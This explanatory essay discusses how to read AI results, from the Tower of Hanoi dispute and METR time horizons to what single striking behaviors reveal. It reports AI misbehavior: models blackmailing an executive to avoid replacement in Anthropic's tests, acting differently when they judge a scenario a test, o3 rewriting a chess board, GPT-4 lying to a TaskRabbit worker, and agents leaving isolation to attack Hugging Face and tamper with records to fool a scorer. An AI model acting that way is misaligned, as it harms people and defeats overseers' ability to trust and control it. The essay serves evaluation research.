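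### Writing a program and following a recipe

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They almost always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a precise result. One of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had failed in Apple's test at about half that number of disks.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so a model could produce one without understanding the puzzle. They compare a model that writes such a program to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method.

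That is a fair reason not to count the program as proof of reasoning. But when Apple's researchers put the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. If the models had failed because they didn't know the method, the algorithm should have helped. Like Lawsen's result, this suggests that the models knew the method but couldn't carry it out for hundreds of moves.

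(Apple found the same with Checker Jumping, but the algorithm for that puzzle tells the model to try moves and back up when they fail. The model still has to search for the solution, so this was not a pure test of following instructions.)

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, removed nearly all the planning from the puzzle. They labeled ten disks in random order to prevent the models from recalling a memorized solution, and gave them a rule for which disk to move: write the number of the move in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The models had to list only the first c moves, and their accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

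Raju and Netrapalli think that small errors build up in a model's attention mechanism, which determines how much weight it gives each earlier token. The model picks a wrong token when the total error passes a threshold. In a simple case of their formula,

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures how noisy the model is. If r is 1/40,000, accuracy is 98 percent at 100 moves, 63 percent at 200 and 22 percent at 400. A chart of these figures would look like a sudden breakdown, although the same process is at work throughout.

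The formula fitted most of their eight tasks well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Even a good fit can't prove what happens inside a model. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models they tested. The stronger evidence is that accuracy collapsed even though the experiment was designed to leave the models almost nothing to work out.

### Later models and outside help

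Later models have done better without tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about twice as many ten-disk puzzles as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and o4-mini solved slightly more, 22 percent. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini solved 73 percent of a set of Tower of Hanoi puzzles of various sizes by itself, and 91 percent with a method built around PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026, so they don't show where the limit is now.

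Outside software can remove the limit for this puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million steps, without a mistake. The system gives each step to a model as a separate task, discards answers that look unreliable, and repeats the question until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes, k.

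Voting works because it stops errors from building up. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer. If the votes are independent, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

For p = 0.99 and k = 4, this is about one in 100 million, and the system would have a 99 percent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. Without voting, its chance would be practically zero. The result shows that a model can be accurate enough on single steps to support very long work, but completing the whole run also depends on the software around it.

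### How the press reported the dispute

News outlets treated the paper as a verdict on AI reasoning. Futurism's *Puzzled by Puzzles* called it "damning" and wrote that "even the simplest of puzzles" had stumped the models. It also reported that their accuracy with seven disks was just under 80 percent, so they usually made more than a hundred moves in a row without a mistake. The article listed Google's Gemini among the models, but Apple's paper contains no test of Gemini.

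The Guardian ran a column by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, under the headline "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do." A child can solve the Tower of Hanoi with a few disks. Apple didn't test any people, so its paper can't show how many children or adults could write out 255 moves without an error.

Coverage of the reply also contained mistakes. 9to5Mac (2025) reported Lawsen's claim that Claude was already reaching its output limit at eight disks, which his corrected figures contradict. *give me a reason ing model*, a commentary on the dispute, blames the Apple paper's presentation for misleading the media. The Apple paper's title did invite a broad reading, though the paper acknowledges that its puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks."

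### Which claims survive

The Tower of Hanoi results are good evidence that the models tested are limited in how reliably they can carry out long, exact procedures without tools or checks. Several teams found this limit with different models and prompts, and neither output limits nor early stopping explains most of it. Whether it is also a limit on reasoning depends partly on how "reasoning" is defined. Shojaee and colleagues count executing logical steps as part of reasoning, while Lawsen treats a long list of moves as little more than typing. Under either definition, someone who needs a thousand exact steps has the same problem and can address it by having the model write a program or by checking each step.

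The short puzzles, which received less attention, are better evidence of a weakness in planning. The models Apple tested failed the three-pair river crossing, which takes 11 moves, often by the fourth move. They also failed Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color, which takes 24. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi almost every time, so accumulated errors can't explain why it failed these shorter puzzles. In one attempt at a crossing with only two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected several legal moves as violations, missed a real violation and then declared its solution perfect.

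But this was a weakness of particular models on particular puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a two-person boat but still had trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat. That is a reason to test a model on planning problems with few solutions before relying on it for similar ones, though it falls well short of showing a fundamental barrier to reasoning.

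## Inferring values or safety from a single striking behavior

People also use single performances to judge what an AI system is like. If a chatbot threatens someone, readers may conclude that it is malicious or wants to stay alive. If it refuses a dangerous request, they may conclude that it is safe. These judgments go beyond the act itself and infer a *disposition*, a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations.

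Inferring a person's values from a single striking act is often reasonable. Most adults have at some time learned a colleague's embarrassing secret, but very few have used it for blackmail. Someone who does so even once is unusual, and will probably still be unusual next month because their memories and habits persist.

A language model's behavior depends heavily on the text it receives. A user can tell it to act as a pirate or a therapist, and it will usually comply. Thousands of copies may run at once with different instructions, and most have no access to each other's conversations. Training does give a model some tendencies that persist across roles and settings, but a single act can't show whether it came from such a tendency or from the situation.

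### The Sydney conversation

In February 2023, New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose talked for about two hours with the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing. He brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self," the part of a personality that people hide, and asked the chatbot about its own. It wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Later it said its name was Sydney, which was Microsoft's internal code name. It also declared its love for Roose and told him he was unhappy in his marriage. The Times printed the transcript under a headline that quoted the words "I want to be alive."

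Those words are weak evidence of a wish to live, because Roose had asked the chatbot to describe a hidden dark side, and it did. The declarations of love are harder to explain as following his prompts, since the chatbot kept returning to them after he tried to change the subject. Other testers reported hostile replies that month, so the problem wasn't confined to one conversation.

Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model, and within days it limited each conversation to five questions. A tendency that appears mainly in long conversations doesn't look much like a character trait, but it is still a fault in a public product. Roose wrote that he knew Sydney wasn't sentient. He worried that such systems would learn to persuade people to do harmful things, which could happen whether or not the systems wanted anything.

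### The blackmail tests

Roose came across Sydney's behavior in a product, but the next famous case came from a test that researchers designed. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its new model Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario. The following month, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described similar tests on 16 models from several companies.

The model plays "Alex," which handles email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions give it the primary goal of serving American interests. The emails show that the company is moving toward a more global approach. An executive named Kyle Johnson plans to replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shares the new goals. The emails also show that Johnson, who is married, is having an affair.

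The researchers tried to close off every other way of protecting Alex's goal. The emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive is out of reach and that Johnson's likely successors agree with him. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave, though they never told a model to blackmail anyone.

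In a second scenario, someone who claims to work for a rival company asks Alex for confidential military designs. The table shows how often six of the models misbehaved in 100 runs of each version.

| | Blackmail: conflicting goal and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking designs: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
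| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

A general malice that some models have and others lack doesn't explain the blackmail, because the same models would then do badly in every column. Qwen3-235B rarely blackmailed anyone but usually leaked the designs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 did the reverse. A drive for self-preservation doesn't explain GPT-4.1's behavior either. It blackmailed Johnson in 80 runs when it faced both replacement and a conflicting goal, but in none when it faced only replacement. Across all 16 models, the average blackmail rate fell from 62 to 33 percent when the researchers removed the conflict over goals. When they also removed the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone.

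Claude Opus 4 provides the strongest evidence that the behavior reflects some kind of disposition. It blackmailed Johnson in 86 percent of runs even when it had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same priorities. In the main version, an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage only lowered its blackmail rate from 96 percent to 37 percent. Simple obedience doesn't explain either result. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the behavior came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up.

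Claude Opus 4 also behaved differently when it thought about whether the situation was real. In another version, the researchers told it to consider first whether it was in a test. In 500 runs, it said it was in a test 64.8 percent of the time and blackmailed Johnson in 6.5 percent of those runs. It said the situation was real 21.4 percent of the time and blackmailed him in 55.1 percent of those. In the rest, it didn't say which it believed. Its overall blackmail rate was therefore between 16 and 30 percent, far lower than in the versions without this instruction.

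The gap between 6.5 and 55.1 percent is a reason to fear that tests make models look safer than they are. But the researchers relied on the model's own statements that it believed the situation was real, rather than assigning that belief, and its stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Anthropic acknowledges this and draws no firm conclusion. It also suspects that mentioning the affair and the replacement so close together suggested to the model that it was meant to use the affair to avoid being replaced.

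### How the press described the tests

VentureBeat wrote that the models "deliberately chose harmful actions." It gave blackmail rates of 65 to 96 percent, a range that leaves out five of the 16 models, which had rates between 0 and 51 percent. Fortune (2025) included Anthropic's warning that the tests had limited the models' choices. Without that warning, a reader could take 96 percent as the chance that an office assistant would blackmail its employer. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

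Edwards (2025) complained in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* that sensational coverage presented design flaws as "intentional guile." This is a fair objection to the headlines, but it shouldn't reassure anyone much, because an employee whose secret reaches the whole company suffers the same harm whether the cause was guile or a design flaw.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), describes four other kinds of failure in newer models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. The researchers were looking for interesting failures, so the rates they report are only rough, but the new cases make it harder to dismiss the earlier result as a peculiarity of one story about an affair.

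### Lessons from talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI *scheming* with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want an AI to have.

A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird." Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but they had no estimate of how often two signs would fit a situation by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence," of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange. The records fit a less exciting explanation, that Nim kept signing until the food came.

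Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in exaggerated language. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games. That supports a claim of cheating, but the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which could simply be bad ones. In another study, models deliberately gave wrong answers after researchers told them to, which mainly shows that models follow instructions.

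They also ask whether a frightening story makes an ordinary result look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver between them, and nobody would worry. If it is told both to finish a task and to shut down, the same wavering looks like resistance to human control. The comparison helps researchers design experiments, because they can change the story and keep the conflict. It doesn't show that the two results are equally harmless, since a system that sometimes fails to shut down is a problem whatever the reason.

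The paper drew a flurry of responses, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* Some of its criticisms fit the blackmail tests poorly. Anthropic did use control conditions, which showed that the blackmail depended on a threat or a conflict over goals. Summerfield and colleagues write that Anthropic "admit" in supplementary material to shutting off other options, but Anthropic explains this at length in the main report. Summerfield and colleagues do say that not every criticism applies to every study, and they praise another Anthropic experiment for its controls.

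The dispute over language is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues object to saying that models "understand that they are scheming" or are "willing" to do harm. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being violent. Even if the comparison is right, words like "want" and "believe" can still be useful. If a model is playing a character, that character's goals help to predict what it will do next. Most users deal with the same character, the helpful assistant, so it would matter a great deal if that character blackmailed people. But if one character has a goal, it would be a mistake to assume that every other character the model can play shares it.

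*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that experiments on scheming often bear little resemblance to real use, and proposes monitoring incidents outside the laboratory. This avoids relying on invented scenarios, but a collection of incidents doesn't include the uneventful runs needed to calculate how often scheming occurs.

### Whether behavior is evidence at all

Some critics of AI go further than asking for controls. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) examines a rule he finds in their arguments, that behavior is no evidence of a mental ability such as deception unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it. The rationale is that people see minds everywhere. The theoretical reason could be a special feature of the system, such as a link between its words and things in the world.

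Rushing shows that this rule has an absurd consequence. An invented example shows how. Suppose a critic's belief that a system has the ability would depend on its behavior and on the feature as follows:

| | System behaves as if it had the ability | System doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 90% | 60% |
| Feature absent | 30% | 10% |

Behavior counts for something in both rows, as it does in the critics' arguments. But the rule also requires that when the critic doesn't know whether the feature is present, the behavior must leave the belief unchanged, say at 40 percent. If *a* is the chance that the feature is present after the behavior, and *b* the chance after its absence, then

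0.9*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.4, so *a* is about 17 percent
0.6*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*) = 0.4, so *b* is 60 percent

The critic would have to believe that the special feature is more likely in a system that doesn't show the behavior. Rushing remarks that, by that reasoning, a trash can that doesn't answer questions is a better candidate for understanding language. He proves that the same result holds for any numbers that follow the rule, and argues that counting behavior as very weak evidence leads to similar problems.

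His argument means we can't ignore the blackmail results altogether, but it doesn't make them strong evidence of any particular motive, because many explanations predict the same message to Johnson. Researchers can tell those explanations apart by changing the situation, as Anthropic did when it removed the conflicting goal.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

By 2026, serious incidents had involved real companies as well as invented ones. That July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises that require an agent to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve data as proof. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the exercises can't be solved through the specified weakness. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 did so, and about 700 joined an attack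 on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

The headline of Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that the agents had turned on their makers. An earlier article, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said the motive was to steal solutions to the exercises. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, then sent investigators to OpenAI for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

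The agents had already worked out how to produce the required data without solving the exercises. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they got the data. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they had.

This doesn't look like hatred of people or a wish to survive. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the other agents. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They tampered with records of their actions mainly to fool the scorer.

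None of this makes the agents safe. METR reports that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. An attack on a company's systems is no less harmful because the attackers wanted a better test score.

How common the behavior was depends on which agents you count. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 700 attackers were a small share. But most of the others apparently never found the message board, so they never had the chance to refuse. The figure of more than 90 percent applies to agents that had found the board, and it would be a poor estimate for agents working alone on tasks they could solve.

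One agent refused to take part in the attack after reasoning that it was malicious. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a commenter asked for the agent's name so that people could honor "virtuous agents." Honoring one agent would make sense if the agents were separate people, but METR estimates that about 95 percent of those involved were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. So the agent that refused was almost certainly a copy of a model whose other copies joined the attack.

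METR's account of the motive is better evidence than the act alone, because it draws on about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote as they reasoned. It is still provisional. The investigators couldn't read so much text themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions that matter most for judging disposition: whether similar incidents had happened before, whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

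Counting both good and bad runs gives an estimate of how often a behavior occurs. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. If the runs were independent, the true rate for runs of that kind was probably between 4 and 15 percent. This rate can't explain why the agents acted as they did, but it would be more useful than the worst of the ten cases to someone planning to use them for similar work.

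### Clean tests and kind answers

People make the opposite mistake when a system behaves well. A week before his column about Sydney, Roose had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favorite search engine. His good experience with search was little evidence of how the chatbot would behave in a long personal conversation.

A single refusal is very weak evidence of safety. A model that complied with a dangerous request half the time would still refuse on the first try half the time. Larger tests are much better, but they can easily miss rare behavior. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance that a test of 300 runs will miss it is

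0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

So about three in four such tests would not detect the harmful behavior. If the model then handled 100,000 tasks a day, it would behave that way about 100 times a day.

When a test of *n* runs finds no cases, the highest plausible rate at 95 percent confidence is about 3/*n*. A test of 300 runs that finds no cases is still consistent with a rate of about 1 percent. The same calculation produced the figure of 275 million miles for self-driving cars.

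The 3/*n* rule holds only if the test resembles actual use. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 didn't blackmail anyone when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals. With 100 clean runs, the rule gives an upper limit of about 3 percent, but only for that version of the emails. With a different version, the rate was 96 percent. Llama 4 Maverick had a clean record in the main blackmail test, but it blackmailed Johnson in 12 percent of runs after the researchers made a short addition to the prompt.

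Running one prompt thousands of times is therefore less informative than it sounds. A better test uses tasks from the work the model will do, with the same tools and access to information, and includes unusual situations such as changed plans or conflicting orders. It must also not look like a test, in case the model behaves better on tasks that do.

The method used to count harmful runs can also fail. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a project in which researchers questioned their own reassuring result because the automatic detectors had performed so badly. Some errors were discovered only when a person read the records. If a detector misses half the harmful runs, a clean result from 300 runs is about as strong evidence as a clean result from 150 runs with a perfect detector.

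A clean result from a large, realistic test is still good evidence that harm is rare in that kind of use. If we dismiss it because the model might be hiding its true nature, then no behavioral test could count as evidence of safety. It would be more useful to identify a situation the test left out and test it.

### When one case is enough

One case can refute a claim that a system never does something. Researchers who look for failures on purpose, a practice called *red-teaming*, often aim to find such a case. They can show that a safeguard can fail without testing a typical situation or measuring precisely how often it fails. Anthropic's blackmail tests did this by showing that the models' safety training did not reliably prevent harmful acts.

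Even this modest use requires knowing what the system did by itself. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs, by claiming to be a person with poor eyesight. Many people cited this as proof that an AI could plan a deception. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. The case shows that GPT-4 could write a convincing lie, but not that it could have found and hired the worker alone.

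One case can also justify caution before anyone knows the rate. Suppose a harmful act would cost a company $10 million and a $1,000 precaution would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of the act is above one in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the chance is lower would take about 30,000 realistic runs in which the act never happens. A company that has seen the act happen once, under conditions at all like its own, has no good reason to wait for those runs before taking the precaution.

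Summerfield and colleagues warn against accepting weaker evidence of scheming on the grounds that its consequences would be terrible, since this invites groupthink and could discredit the whole field. The calculation above doesn't require weaker standards of evidence. The company can regard the act as very unlikely and still take the precaution, just as people buy fire insurance without believing their house will burn down.

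How much caution a single case justifies depends on how burdensome the precaution is. After the blackmail tests, Anthropic advised companies to have a person approve any action that can't be undone, and to think about how much information a model needs. These steps are often easy enough to be worth taking after one worrying result. Giving up AI agents altogether would be a much bigger sacrifice for many companies, and they would need to know how often models behave this way in work like theirs to decide whether it was worthwhile.

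## Reporting AI performance so that peaks and failures are read correctly

A headline about a medal or a screenshot of a blunder shows how a model did on one task. One remedy is to publish results for other tasks beside it, as OpenAI did late in 2026 for the coding agents its researchers use. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35 percent that involved launching that training, and 25 percent that involved writing code to run finished models. A reader who saw only the first figure might think the agents could nearly replace the researchers. OpenAI was measuring its own agents, but a breakdown like this at least gives outsiders specific claims to check.

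### Measuring jaggedness

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a standard chart, the *jaggedness profile*, that shows how far a model performs above or below people on each task in a list. The list could cover mental abilities such as memory, practical skills such as writing, or the jobs people give to AI. Practical skills are probably the easiest for users to interpret, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them.

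To put different tests on the same scale, the researchers convert each score to a z-score:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They cap z-scores at a limit such as 3 or −3 so that one vastly superhuman result can't swamp the others. The *jaggedness index*, J, is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across N tasks:

J = √(Σ(z − average z)² / N)

Their worked example uses AIME, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

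| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. It fell because Gemini 3 Pro improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

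An index of 0 means a model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a uniformly poor model also scores 0. The index also doesn't show which tasks a model is bad at, so users need the full profile to see that.

Both depend heavily on the comparison group. The people who take AIME are strong mathematics students. Compared with adults in general, Gemini 2.5 Pro would almost certainly reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would raise its index from 1.50 to 2.01. Both also depend on the tests' maximum scores. A model that got everything right would have z-scores of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, so its index would still be 0.47. AIME also couldn't measure how far the model's mathematical ability went beyond the contest.

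Morris and colleagues use the example to illustrate the method and leave proper measurements to later research. They also expect users to sometimes see a different profile from the one benchmarks show, for instance because some users don't know how to prompt the model well.

### Matching abilities to demands

With only a jaggedness profile, a user still has to guess whether a model can do a particular new task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict this by rating what each question demands on 18 scales, which run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A puzzle about someone's false belief might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a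 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o used written rules to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

The researchers define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. To estimate it, they use only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. On the natural science scale, Llama 3.1 405B answered 62 percent of these questions correctly and had an estimated ability of 4.3. If the test had contained many more copies of the hardest questions, the model's score would have dropped below 40 percent, but its estimated ability would have stayed the same.

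Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands a 4 on the second scale, where the model has only a 2. Someone impressed by its 4 on the third scale might expect it to succeed.

This approach can also explain some contradictory headlines. Microsoft, whose researchers took part in the project, reports in *ADeLe* that the same model can score above 90 percent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 percent on another because the tests make different demands. The separate scale for length distinguishes long tasks from hard ones, a distinction that was part of the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi.

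For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. To test each program, they checked how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing would score 50 percent, and so would a benchmark average, since it assigns every question the same chance. The table compares the programs with a language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions.

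| Questions being predicted | Program using ratings | Language model using text |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 84% | 84% |
| From new tasks | 81% | 79% |
| From new benchmarks | 75% | 69% |

The ratings therefore helped most on the least familiar questions. But predictions for o1, the strongest model in the study, fell from 85 percent on familiar tasks to 71 percent on new benchmarks.

Microsoft claims "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 results, 88 percent is GPT-4o's figure for comparing pairs of questions from familiar tasks, not the share of predictions that were correct. That share would also be hard to interpret, because o1 got 84 percent of the questions right. Someone who always predicted success would therefore be correct 84 percent of the time without knowing where the model fails.

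The study covered only text, included few questions hard enough to challenge o1, and used models that are now well out of date. The method may also fail to predict foolish mistakes, because it mainly predicts failure when a question demands more ability than the model has. The car wash question would probably get low ratings on almost every scale, so the program might well predict success even for a model that recommends walking.

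### Stating the success threshold

Both kinds of profile still need a definition of success, and METR's *time horizon* shows how much that definition matters. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* explains that METR has models attempt tasks that people have also done, fits a curve to the models' success rates, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. METR also publishes a version for 80 percent.

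In August 2025 a LessWrong user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures for GPT-5. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. The curve has roughly this form, where t is the time a person takes, h is the 50 percent horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

GPT-5's two horizons imply that b is about 0.81. If the curve held for very short tasks, the horizon would be about 4 minutes at 95 percent success and half a minute at 99 percent. GPT-5 would also have about a 26 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task. An admirer and a critic could therefore quote anything from half a minute to eight hours for the same model, depending on the success rate they chose.

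The threshold can change which model comes first. At 50 percent, Grok 4 had a longer horizon than o3 (1 hour 50 minutes compared with 1 hour 32 minutes). At 80 percent, the leaders before GPT-5 were o3 and Claude Opus 4, with 20 minutes each.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus criticizes the excitement over Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50 percent horizon was about 16 hours. He objects that METR's graph, which requires only 50 percent success, "does not address reliable performance." He is right that the 16-hour figure doesn't show how long a task the model could be trusted with. But Witkin, who is also critical of the graph, notes that 80 percent horizons have grown at a similar rate. Models have therefore become more reliable on tasks of a given length, even if they are still far from reliable on the longest ones. Neither horizon shows whether a model fails on the same tasks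 every time. Measuring that requires repeated runs and a metric such as pass^k.

A reported time horizon also needs a margin of error. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's limit was.

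Changes to the tasks make old and new figures hard to compare. METR has revised its original suite, and by April 2026 its chart gave the same GPT-5 model a new 50 percent horizon of about three hours. METR published another update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

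Success on real work can be lower than a benchmark horizon suggests. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 percent. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. The comparison is loose, since the models and tasks differ and OpenAI estimated both the times and the successes. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do 16 hours' worth of work in any office job.

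### Finding out how a model succeeded or failed

Even a complete set of scores can mislead if a model gets its answers in an unexpected way. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell recommends borrowing methods from research on babies and animals. Researchers should vary the questions, run control experiments to rule out other explanations, look for evidence of how a system reached its answers, and study its mistakes.

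Her example of a control comes from a 2007 experiment. Babies watched a wooden puppet struggle up a hill. In one scene a second puppet pushed it to the top, and in another a different puppet pushed it back down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper, which suggested that they preferred kind behavior. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original team disputed this, but in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

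It took 17 years to get that far, while AI companies replace their models within months. But once somebody has thought of a good control for language models, equivalent to moving the bounce, others can reuse it on each new model.

Controls can also expose memorized answers. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but much worse on later ones. This is strong evidence that it had seen many of the earlier problems, though the comparison is fair only if the later ones were equally hard.

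Studying a model's mistakes can reveal abilities that its score doesn't reflect. When Mitchell's group gave models the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures, the models did badly, but in some cases they stated the right rule and misjudged the size of the grid. Anyone counting only correct grids would have mistaken a vision problem for an abstract reasoning problem. Mitchell also cites research in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unusual piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. A user who knows this can check unusual answers more carefully.

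### Which remedies researchers have tried on readers

Experiments have found that expressing uncertainty in words can make people trust wrong answers less, and that presenting an AI as a "black box" may reduce overuse.

Zhou and colleagues showed that a program could use the ratings in their profiles to predict a model's successes, but they did not show that people who saw the ratings would predict those successes better. Morris and colleagues did not test their profiles on users. They acknowledge that the information might confuse people and call for research on how to present it. The response to METR's graph supports this concern. The graph's 50 percent threshold was public, but people often misinterpreted it because its measures were complex, according to MIT Technology Review as relayed by Newsroom America.

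Researchers could directly test whether a profile helps people predict a model's failures. They would give some people a headline score and others a profile, ask both groups which new tasks the model would fail, and compare the answers with the model's results.

### Questions for any demonstration or blunder

Readers can use the same methods to question a single result, even when nobody has published a full report.

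- How many attempts were there? The results of every run, including the boring ones, would show whether someone had picked out the best or the worst.
- Who chose the task, and why? Results are more informative when someone fixed the list of tasks in advance, as a jaggedness profile requires.
- Which model was it, and with what settings? The result is evidence about the version and conditions in the test.
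- Do variants give the same result? Some variants should keep the right answer the same, and others should change it.
- What does the conclusion require? A reader can list what the larger job demands and check which of those demands the performance tested. The required success rate belongs on that list too.

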